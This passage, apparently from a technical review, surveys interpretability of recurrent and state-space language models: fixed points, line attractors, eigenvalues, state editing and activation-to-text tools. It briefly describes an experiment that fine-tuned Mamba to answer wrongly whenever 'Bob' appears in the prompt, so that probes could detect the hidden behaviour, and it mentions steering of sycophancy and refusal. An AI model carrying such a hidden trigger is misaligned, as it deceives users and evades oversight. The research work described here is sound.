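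The recurrent Jacobian $J$ contains the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state, and the input Jacobian $J^{\text{inp}}$ contains those with respect to the input. Each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of $J$ by the eigenvalue $\lambda$. If $|\lambda|$ is below 1, the displacement fades and its effect is lost. If $|\lambda|$ is near 1, the displacement persists, and if $|\lambda|$ is above 1, it grows. A fading displacement falls to about 37 per cent of its original size in $1/|\ln|\lambda||$ steps, which is 1.4 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.5, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999.

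A network with only two numbers in its state can illustrate all of this. It reads reviews and updates

$a_t = a_{t-1} + (1 - 2b_{t-1})\,s_t, \qquad b_t = 0.5\,b_{t-1} + n_t$

where $s_t$ is 1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for other words, and $n_t$ is 1 for "not" and 0 otherwise. With zero input, $a$ stays the same and $b$ halves, so $q = b^2/8$. Gradient descent from the state (3, 0.8) lowers $b$ to 0 and leaves $a$ at 3. From another start it ends at another value of $a$, because every state with $b = 0$ is a fixed point. Together these states form a line. The eigenvalue is 1 along the line and 0.5 across it, so the network keeps $a$ indefinitely and loses $b$ within a few words. A line of this kind, which attracts nearby states and holds them where they arrive, is a line attractor. Here it stores a running total, and "good good bad" ends at 1.

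Other networks use separate fixed points. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by a brief pulse. Searching from 600 states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. As they gradually strengthened a pulse, the state passed closer to a saddle, then crossed to the other memory. The remaining two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

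### A line of stable states in sentiment classifiers

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to networks that read text. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and update gate RNNs to classify reviews from the Yelp, IMDB and SST datasets as positive or negative. They used a vector of zeros as the constant input, which isn't the embedding of any word but is very close to the average of all the word embeddings.

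In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the hidden state. The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay close to a one-dimensional curve running in the direction that the output layer uses to score sentiment. At these points, the slowest direction kept information for around 1,000 words and the next two for around 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so only a few directions can carry anything from beginning to end.

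The linear approximation also shows how a word gets into this memory. The effect of a word $x$ on the state $k$ steps later is

$J^k J^{\text{inp}} x = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, r_i\,(\ell_i^\top J^{\text{inp}} x)$

Each left eigenvector $\ell_i$ measures how much of the word's immediate effect enters direction $i$, and the right eigenvector $r_i$ is the direction in which the state then moves. For the slowest direction, $\lambda_i$ is nearly 1, so the word's position in the review hardly changes its effect. Positive words such as "amazing" moved the state one way along the curve, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words had little effect, so the LSTM was in effect counting positive and negative words.

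Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in the other networks and datasets, although the simple recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. A curve through the state space usually involves many units. That would fit Donnelly and Roegiest's finding that many units besides the sentiment unit carry information about sentiment, though they studied a different LSTM.

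The linear approximation was fairly accurate one word ahead. Starting from the LSTM's real state and using the nearest fixed point, it predicted the next state with an error of about 10 per cent. This is a lenient test, because a state that moves slowly is easy to predict one word ahead. Over many words the errors accumulated, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. The line attractor therefore explains what the network does but cannot replace it.

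The task requires little more than counting. On Yelp, a classifier that ignores word order scored 93.37 per cent, compared with 95.84 per cent for the best of the four recurrent networks, and on IMDB it beat all four.

A line of fixed points is not enough for tasks with more categories. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (*The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, 2020) found that in networks sorting news into three subjects, the fixed points form a rough triangle with a corner for each subject. A word like "football" moves the state towards the corner for sport. In general, $N$ exclusive categories gave a shape with $N-1$ dimensions, since only the differences between the scores matter. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, reports that networks trained on the same task tend to share an arrangement of fixed points even when their weights differ widely, so such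 shapes are less likely to be accidents of one training run.

### How "not" changes the words after it

In the two-number network, "not" sets $b$ to 1, so a "good" that follows subtracts 1 from the total instead of adding it. In the linear approximation, "good" always adds 1, even after "not", because $b$ is 0 on the line and the approximation drops the product of $b$ and $s$.

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) therefore also calculates the input Jacobian away from the line, at the state the network reaches just after a particular word. It mainly studies a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 per cent, so it made some use of word order.

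They measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the GRU's response to the next word. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" had large effects, as did some less obvious words, including "two" and "poisoning". These words push the state off the line, almost entirely within one plane, and the state returns to the line over the next five to ten words. During that time, negators make positive words count as more negative and negative words as more positive, while words like "extremely" strengthen both.

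Two tests support this account. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the state's component in that plane at every step, the GRU stopped handling such phrases properly but still added up positive and negative words. They also built the mechanism into the classifier that ignores word order, adding modifier words whose influence decays and extra weight for the beginnings and ends of reviews. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU. A much simpler model with nearly the GRU's accuracy is better support for the explanation than a suggestive plot.

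The analysis also showed that the starting state the GRU learned during training lies far from the line, where it acts much like the word "extremely". The first words of a review therefore count for more. Removing this effect reduced the number of correct classifications on the test set by only 68, but the effect could distort a short synthesised input, because all of its words are near the start. Words at the end also count for more, because part of each word's effect takes about 50 words to fade. A similar effect may explain why adding "Wonderful" to the end of short reviews misled Donnelly and Roegiest's classifier so badly.

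### What a synthesised input leaves out

Suppose a simpler network keeps only a total, $a_t = \lambda a_{t-1} + s_t$. The five-word input that maximises $a$ is "good good good good good" whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 0.5. But after ten neutral words, a single "good" still contributes 1 to the first network's total and only 0.001 to the second's. The maximum activations also differ, at 5 and about 1.9, but we can't tell why from those numbers alone. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ explains the difference because it describes how the network carries its total forward and combines it with each new word.

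Vanishing gradients make early inputs hard to optimise, but they are useful for analysing the hidden state. Near a fixed point, the long product of derivatives reduces to powers of the Jacobian's eigenvalues $\lambda$, and a small $\lambda$ identifies a direction in which the network loses information about earlier inputs.

The method is less helpful for finding out what the stored information means. Maheswaranathan and colleagues already knew that their networks classified sentiment, and they used a separate classifier to decide which words were positive. For an unfamiliar network, a researcher would probably have to start with a corpus search or synthesised text to get an idea of what the slow directions represent.

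### Where the approach runs into difficulty

Researchers hold a network's input constant to find its fixed points, but a network reading text never receives a constant input, and the fixed points can depend on which constant they pick. Sussillo and Barak trained one network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a steady input selecting the frequency. Each frequency had its own fixed point, which existed only while the network received the input for that frequency. Zero is a reasonable choice for a sentiment classifier, because most words barely affect the score. A language model has no obvious neutral input, because almost any token changes which token is likely to come next.

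Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, point out that linearising a network around its fixed points isn't guaranteed to work, and that it can be unclear which fixed point to use for a given state. They instead train the network together with a linear approximation and a second network that chooses where to linearise. In a three-bit memory task, this approximation could run for a whole sequence with much less error than the fixed-point method. But the approach requires training a new network, so it can't explain one that already exists.

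The networks and tasks have also been small. Sussillo and Barak describe their own tasks as "intentionally simple", and most later work on text concerns classification. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) also studies classification, using networks that identify what a user's request is for. A classifier can often work with a few running totals. A language model must also track information such as which noun the next verb must agree with and which brackets are still open, so there is little reason to expect its state to stay near a line or a triangle.

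### State gradients and extracted automata

*State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis* (Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues, 2018) applied a related technique to language modelling. It calculated how an LSTM language model's cell state changes with the embedding of a word some number of steps earlier, averaged these gradients over a corpus, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in embedding space that affect the state most. Much of a word's effect faded within about five words, but some remained after more than 20. Pronouns had the largest immediate effect, followed by nouns and verbs. The averages may understate how much the network retains, because effects of opposite sign in different contexts cancel, and a network can hold information even where its gradient is tiny.

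Another technique replaces the network with a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Early versions divided the range of every unit into intervals, so even with two intervals per unit, a network of 100 units would have about $10^{30}$ regions. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead used an algorithm that proposes an automaton, looks for a sequence on which it and the network disagree, and revises the automaton. They applied the algorithm to GRUs and LSTMs that accept or reject strings from simple artificial languages, and it exposed mistakes in networks that had scored 100 per cent on their test data. For some networks, though, the process can lead to an automaton with more than 30,000 states, too many to read easily.

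### Fixed points in recent language models

Some of the newest work on fixed points concerns looped language models, which pass the same text through the same layers repeatedly. They are recurrent over depth, and they don't have to compress earlier text into a state of fixed size. But they suit fixed-point analysis unusually well because their input is constant. Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many such models each layer in the loop converges to its own fixed point, so the computation settles into a cycle. In a looped model called Huginn, according to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), different tokens settle after different numbers of passes, and the number depends little on a token's position in the text.

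In models that carry a state from token to token, such as Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, the update within a layer is usually affine. For a given input, the layer multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds something to it. One can then read off the eigenvalues without searching for fixed points. For Gated DeltaNet, *MIRA* (2026) writes the update as

$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$

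where $S_t$ is the matrix state, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the current key and value, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are gates. The eigenvalue is $\alpha_t(1-\beta_t)$ in the direction of the current key and $\alpha_t$ in all others. With gates of 0.99 and 0.5, a token erases about half of what the layer has stored under its own key and 1 per cent of everything else.

The fixed points of such a layer are much less informative, because under a constant input its state would converge to one that holds only that input's key and value, whatever it had stored before.

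*Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) examines the eigenvalues of Mamba-130M, a pretrained model with 24 layers. Each layer has a fixed set of eigenvalues, which it raises to the power of a timestep that depends on the current token. For example, an eigenvalue of 0.5 with a timestep of 0.1 keeps 93 per cent of the old value in the hidden state. In many layers the timestep jumps at the start of a sentence, so those layers discard more there. Layers 16 and 17 do not show this pattern. Most eigenvalues in the model are close to 0, but these two layers have more near 0.5.

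To test whether these two layers carry information over long distances, Yamamoto and colleagues disabled the recurrent part of one layer at a time and asked the model to repeat a six-digit number from the beginning of a long text. With recurrence disabled in layer 17, the model failed every time, even with texts of only 600 tokens. But it also failed when they disabled recurrence in layer 0, and doing so in layers 7, 13 or 16 reduced accuracy considerably. As the researchers note, some of these layers may be necessary for processing any text, so the test only moderately supports the interpretation based on eigenvalues.

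An affine layer also can't store information in the way Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network did. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, give a short proof. Suppose some sequence of inputs should leave two stored states $c_1$ and $c_2$ unchanged, and its overall effect is $F(h) = Ah + b$. Subtracting $F(c_2) = c_2$ from $F(c_1) = c_1$ gives

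$A(c_1 - c_2) = c_1 - c_2$

If an affine layer stores two states as fixed points, its eigenvalue along the direction between them is exactly 1, so an error in that direction never fades. A tanh unit, however, can pull its state back to whichever stored value is nearer. An affine layer can still have a line attractor, which requires an eigenvalue of 1 along the line.

Chung and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on sequences of up to 60 steps. One task was parity, tracking whether a count is odd or even. Another was tracking the order of three objects as they change places. The table gives the longest tested sequence (maximum 1,000 steps) on which each network was at least 90 per cent accurate.

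| Network | Parity, one layer | Parity, two layers | Three objects, one layer | Three objects, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network with tanh | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mamba | did not learn | 60 | did not learn | did not learn |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | did not learn | 200 |
| Affine network with input-dependent gates | 1,000 | 700 | 500 | 1,000 |

The last row shows that an affine network can sometimes run for a long time before its errors become too large. The tasks are also artificial, and a complete language model has non-linear layers between its recurrent ones, so it might correct errors that a single layer cannot.

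The dynamics of complete models are still mostly unexplored. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) proves that the first token acts as an attractor in an idealised deep Mamba, but leaves the connection to real models to future work. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) calculates the eigenvalues for a whole block of Mamba-370M over 128 tokens and finds a broad range of slow directions, whereas the sentiment classifiers had only a few. These results aren't directly comparable, because the sentiment studies looked at a single step of the state. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have mapped the fixed points of a complete pretrained model such as Mamba-2 or RWKV-7 as it reads text.

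## Reading and editing the state of current recurrent language models

Besides analysing the dynamics of the state, researchers have read words out of it, replaced parts of it, and copied it from one text into another. Most of these methods show how a feature affects the model's output, not which inputs activate it.

### What each token writes

Like a Mamba-2 layer, a Gated DeltaNet layer writes the outer product of a key and a value into its state $S_t$ for each token, and reads the state with a query $q_t$ by computing $S_t^\top q_t$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the outer product is the $i$th number in the key times the $j$th number in the value. If a key has length 1 and is at right angles to all the other keys, a query equal to that key returns only the value written with it, scaled down by the gates.

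Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, explain the erasing step as a correction. Once the gate $\alpha_t$ has faded the old state, the layer looks up what the state returns for the new key, and writes a share $\beta_t$ of the difference between that and the new value:

$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}^\top k_t)^\top$

This is the update given earlier, rearranged.

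As an example, take a state of four numbers with both gates at 1. A token with key (1, 0) and value (3, 1) fills the first row, and a token with key (0, 1) and value (−2, 4) fills the second. A third token then has key (1, 0) again, with value (5, 5). The layer finds (3, 1) under that key and replaces it, which gives

$S = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$

Mamba-2 has no erasing step, so it would add the new value to the old one and hold (8, 6) in the first row.

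Now suppose a second layer rotates all its keys and queries by the same angle, so that (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) becomes (−0.8, 0.6). After the same three tokens, its state is

$S' = \begin{pmatrix} 4.6 & -0.2 \\ 2.8 & 6.4 \end{pmatrix}$

Each rotated query returns what the original query returned, so the two layers behave identically, yet the top right entry is 5 in one and −0.2 in the other. Searching for the text that maximises this entry could therefore give quite different results for the two layers. In a trained model, the functions that compute the keys may favour some coordinates over others, so the entries may not be completely arbitrary. But the way the layer stores and reads information doesn't give any single entry a meaning of its own.

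A single entry in the state also sums contributions from every token the layer still retains. A typical head's state has 128 rows and 128 columns, or 16,384 entries. At most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another, so in a long text the keys overlap and a query returns a blend of several values. A whole write, or a direction in the state, seems a better target than a single entry.

### Transformer tools on Mamba and RWKV

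Researchers can avoid the problem by studying the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Mamba and RWKV have one, as transformers do. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three tools that other researchers had developed on transformers.

The first was steering. They took multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy, averaged the activations for answers that showed the behaviour, and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba 2.8b, compared with 0.2 in BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same dataset. Steering had almost no effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model.

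Paulo and colleagues also computed a steering vector for the recurrent state, which has no direct counterpart in a transformer. One edit to the state just before the model's reply can affect everything after it. They subtracted the state after "Write in English" from the state after "Use French", added half the difference to the state of RWKV-v5 7b, and asked for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already changes what the layers write into the state.

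The tuned lens turns the residual stream in a middle layer into a prediction of the next token. A researcher trains a small linear map for each layer so that the layer's predictions resemble the model's final ones. In Mamba and RWKV-v4, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.

The last tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes only on prompts without "Bob", but these probes could often recover the right answer on prompts that included the name.

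Steering shows what a direction does, but the researcher has to choose the contrasting texts in advance. The tuned lens shows which output is most likely given a layer's state. A probe shows only that some information is present, and the model may not use it. None of these tools would suggest an unexpected input the way an image from Lucid can.

Sparse autoencoders are better for finding out what a feature responds to. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) trained them on the residual streams of Mamba-130M and the transformer Pythia-160M, two models trained on the same text. The researchers ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia latent, looked for the Mamba latent whose activation was most closely correlated with it.

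| Where they looked for a match to each Pythia latent | Mean correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia, trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
| A second autoencoder on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore made little more difference than retraining the same transformer. The comparison slightly overstates how well Mamba matches the transformer, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidate latents. The closest matches were also mostly simple latents that respond to single tokens. Still, when Wang and colleagues compared individual units in the two models instead of latents, they found almost no matches.

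Researchers can run corpus search or token search on residual-stream latents, much as they do for a transformer, to learn what input the latents respond to. But these latents represent what a layer passes on at the current token and leave out whatever the state holds for later tokens.

*Towards Universality* also traced how Mamba continues a repeated pattern. After a text of the form "A B … A", a language model tends to predict B. The researchers replaced the state in one layer at a time with the state from an altered text, and replacing it in layer 17 had the largest effect. Yamamoto and colleagues' number-recall test on the same model also singled out layer 17, so two different experiments suggest that this layer's state serves as long-term memory.

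However, Mamba stored B one token after B's own position, because a short convolution in each layer mixes a token with the few before it. Anyone who collects corpus examples for a feature of the state should therefore also check the preceding tokens.

### Reading words from the state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, adapted a related lens to the recurrent state. Their Jacobian lens estimates how much the state contributes to the residual stream of the last layer, at the current token and all later ones:

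$r_t = J s_t, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial s_t}\sum_{u \ge t} z_u\right]$

Here $s_t$ is the state flattened into a vector, $z_u$ is the last layer's residual stream at token $u$, and the average is over 1,000 Wikipedia texts. The model's own output layer then turns $r_t$ into a score for each word. Gradients are fairly reliable here because in Mamba they fade only as fast as the stored content does.

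Wang and Reid tested the lens on prompts that require an intermediate step, such as naming a country before giving its language. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how high the intermediate word ranks in the vocabulary at the best layer. For Mamba-2, reading the state scored higher than reading the residual stream in all six kinds of task, including arithmetic with several operations (0.795 against 0.460) and correcting typos (0.706 against 0.303). The evidence is weaker for poetry, where the score was 0.101 and about half of that remained when they shuffled the entries of the state.

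They also edited the state by moving it from the direction for one word towards the direction for another, which often brought the new word into the model's top five predictions. Suppose the model is working out which language is spoken in Brazil, and the edit changes Brazil to Mexico. If the state held the country as an intermediate step, the answer should change from Portuguese to Spanish. In such tests, the model often produced the edited word itself, "Mexico", instead. The lens therefore finds directions that make the model produce a word, but this doesn't show that the model reasons with them. Like steering, the lens shows what the state does, but not which inputs put the word there.

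### A dictionary of single writes

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) comes closest to describing both sides. An ordinary sparse autoencoder for one head's state would need 16,384 numbers per latent, and one latent could mix many writes. Young gives each latent the same shape as a write, the outer product of a key-like vector $w_i$ and a value-like vector $v_i$, which takes only 256 numbers. For each head studied, an autoencoder with 2,048 latents learned to reconstruct the head's states from Qwen3.5-0.8B processing web text.

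Because a latent has the shape of a write, it can take the place of one:

1. At a token where latents are active, pick the most active one.
2. Remove the token's own write from the state and insert the latent, scaled by its activation.
3. Finish running the model and measure how far its prediction has moved, using the KL divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions.
4. Repeat with the write deleted and nothing in its place, and with a random latent instead.

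At 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions, the prediction was closer to normal with the latent than with the write deleted. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the latent and 1.09 with the deletion, but in layer 1 the figures were 2.07 and 2.82, so the prediction was far from normal either way. Young also reports that deleting every write where one large class of latents is active adds only 0.005 bits per token to the model's prediction error, which is hard to reconcile with such large divergences.

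The latents' write shape may not explain why the method works on this model. Young also trained an ordinary autoencoder on the same states and inserted the single outer product that best approximated its output. This insertion beat deletion 91.36 per cent of the time, compared with 91.25 per cent for the write-shaped latents. But on Mamba-2, the matching shape helped by about 6.5 percentage points.

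The results on other models were mixed.

| Model | Positions tested | Latent closer to normal than deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 4,851 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 2,500 | 88.1% |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | 395 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 600 | 48% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 6,591 | 45.3% |

In the last three rows, inserting a latent was no better than deleting the write. Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* that DeltaNet cannot clear its memory quickly because it has no gate that fades the whole state. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the whole accumulated state, but the test replaces only the newest write, and Young argues that in DeltaNet the accumulated history swamps that write. The failure on Qwen3.5-4B is more worrying for scaling the method up. The larger model's autoencoder rebuilt the state more accurately than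 the small one's, so better reconstruction does not guarantee latents that can replace writes.

Young also derives a formula for what a latent does to the score of a particular next word. If a small amount of latent $i$ enters the state at token $t_0$, the change in the word's logit at a later token $t$ is roughly proportional to

$\Delta\ell \approx G\,(w_i \cdot q_t)\,(v_i \cdot u)$

where $u$ is the word's vector in the output layer and $G$ is the product of the forget gates between the two tokens. The second factor means that a stored feature does nothing until a later token asks for it. In an image network one asks only what activates a unit, whereas a feature in the state also has a reader, and its effect depends on what that reader's query looks like.

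The formula accounts for a median of 98 per cent of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.98$). Young describes it as having no fitted parameters, but according to an appendix, $G$ was fitted to the measurements by least squares. The fit also covers mainly the words whose scores changed most. In a stricter test, a direction calculated to raise a chosen word's score was written into the state at one position. The change had the right sign in 84.6 per cent of trials, but its predicted and actual sizes had a correlation of only 0.162. On Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, the formula did worse than guessing the average effect.

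To steer the model's output, Young wrote such a direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of a normal write. Among words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, this raised the share that appeared in the next 20 tokens from 33.3 to 100 per cent. The 300 trials used only 30 prompts, so they are not independent. Words that did not fit the context never appeared. The same procedure had no effect on Mamba-2. Paulo and colleagues had steered through a recurrent state two years earlier, although Young believes this work was the first to do so.

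Young used real text to describe what the latents respond to. One latent is active at punctuation beside the numbers in a list, and another is active at pieces of a name that the text has just introduced. These descriptions need some care because the autoencoder reads the whole state, so a latent's activity at one token may be due to something an earlier token wrote to the state.

The latents also depend on the autoencoder's random seed. When Young retrained the autoencoder with other seeds, fewer than 1 per cent of the latents had a close match in the new dictionary. Wang and colleagues found much better agreement between autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model, but they compared when latents were active, whereas Young compared their directions, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the state. If a latent exists in only one of several equally good dictionaries, synthesising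 the input that activates it most would reveal something about that dictionary but perhaps little about the model.

### How hybrid models use the state to look things up

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) found that in a hybrid such as Qwen3.5, the recurrent layers determine which facts the attention layers look up in the text, even though the attention layers keep a cache of every token. The paper calls the recurrent layers "linear attention" and ordinary attention "softmax attention".

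Their prompts contain a small dictionary, with entries such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and then ask for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, the lookup first succeeds at layer 19, an attention layer. An attention layer forms a query vector at the current token, compares it with a key vector for each earlier token, and retrieves most from the tokens that match best. Layers 16 to 18 are Gated DeltaNet layers.

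Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions and copied parts of the model's activity from one to the other. They counted how often the model then answered the first prompt's question.

| What they copied into the second prompt | Share of answers redirected |
|---|---|
| Output of layers 16–18 at the last token | 0.99 |
| Recurrent state of layers 16–18 | 0.99 |
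| Recurrent state of layers 0–2 or 12–14 | 0.00 |
| Input to layers 16–18 at the last token | 0.00 |

For the second row, they copied the state just before the last token, then let the model read the second prompt's last token as usual. The state of these three layers must therefore hold the key the model is about to look up. With other dictionary formats, copying the layers' output redirected 97 to 98 per cent of answers.

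The researchers also tested the query separately from the keys it is compared with. When they gave layer 19 the query that the model forms without layers 16 to 18, the layer attended most to the right entry in only about half of the prompts. When they changed only the keys in the same way, the layer attended most to the right entry in every prompt.

Deleting layers 16 to 18 would have been misleading. With them deleted, layer 19 hardly attended to the right entry, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers retrieved the value themselves. Copying the output of any one of the three layers never changed the answer, although copying all three nearly always did. Someone who inspected single units, or even single layers, could easily conclude that these layers have nothing to do with the task.

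The same function carries over between architectures. Granite4.0-1B, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, answered only 1 per cent of questions correctly without its corresponding block of recurrent layers. It answered 92 per cent correctly when that block was replaced with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, with linear maps converting between the two models' activations. In larger models the function is spread across more blocks, and redirecting the answers of Qwen3.5-27B required copying from several at once.

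This experiment probably gives the clearest account so far of what a recurrent state does in a current model, though it comes from one artificial task with single-token answers. It identifies what the state holds at one moment, but because it copies the whole state of three layers, it doesn't show which part of that state holds the key or which other inputs would produce the same contents.

### Translating activations into text

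Some recent methods skip the search for an input and have a language model describe an activation in words. In a natural language autoencoder, one model turns an activation into a short English text and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the quantity that training reduces as

$\mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \cos\left(R(z),\, h\right)\right]$

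where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the text and $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) credits the method to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who applied it to three of Anthropic's Claude models.

The descriptions reflect both the input and what the model will do, to some degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that, before the main training, the two models learn from summaries of the text preceding each activation, which probably inclines the descriptions towards the input. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that further training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting what the model will do, while also adding more details that the context doesn't support. Chen slowed the growth of false details by training on the whole range of activations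 that would fit a description, instead of a single one.

An activation oracle is similar but answers a specific question about the activations, so a user can ask about the input or what the model will do next. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads the residual stream at every layer. In a hybrid model, those activations include what the recurrent layers have just read from their states, but not the states themselves.

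*SAEVerbalizer* describes a sparse autoencoder's latents instead of activations. In its best version, built on Gemma 3 27B, the descriptions matched the reference explanations for 52 per cent of ordinary test latents in an early layer and 27 per cent in a late one. With the 1B model, the match rate stayed below 20 per cent. Because the reference explanations came from corpus examples, a match mainly shows that the method describes what a latent responds to.

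As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a verbaliser for a recurrent state. The nearest equivalent, Wang and Reid's lens, produces a list of single words. Size is one likely obstacle. A short description can plausibly capture much of one residual-stream vector, but a recurrent state can contain tens of millions of numbers and may hold traces of hundreds of earlier tokens. The text would have to leave most of that out, and training for reconstruction would favour the parts with the largest values, whether or not the model uses them at any later token.

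*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended these autoencoders to use activations from several layers and positions at once, which made the descriptions more useful for auditing the model. With a recurrent state, it might be more practical to describe one write at a time. The layer's output matrix maps the value-like half of a WriteSAE latent to a direction in the residual stream, and a tool like *SAEVerbalizer* already takes such directions as input. The description would cover what the write contributes when a later token reads it. Finding which texts cause the write, and which later tokens read it, would still require searching through text.
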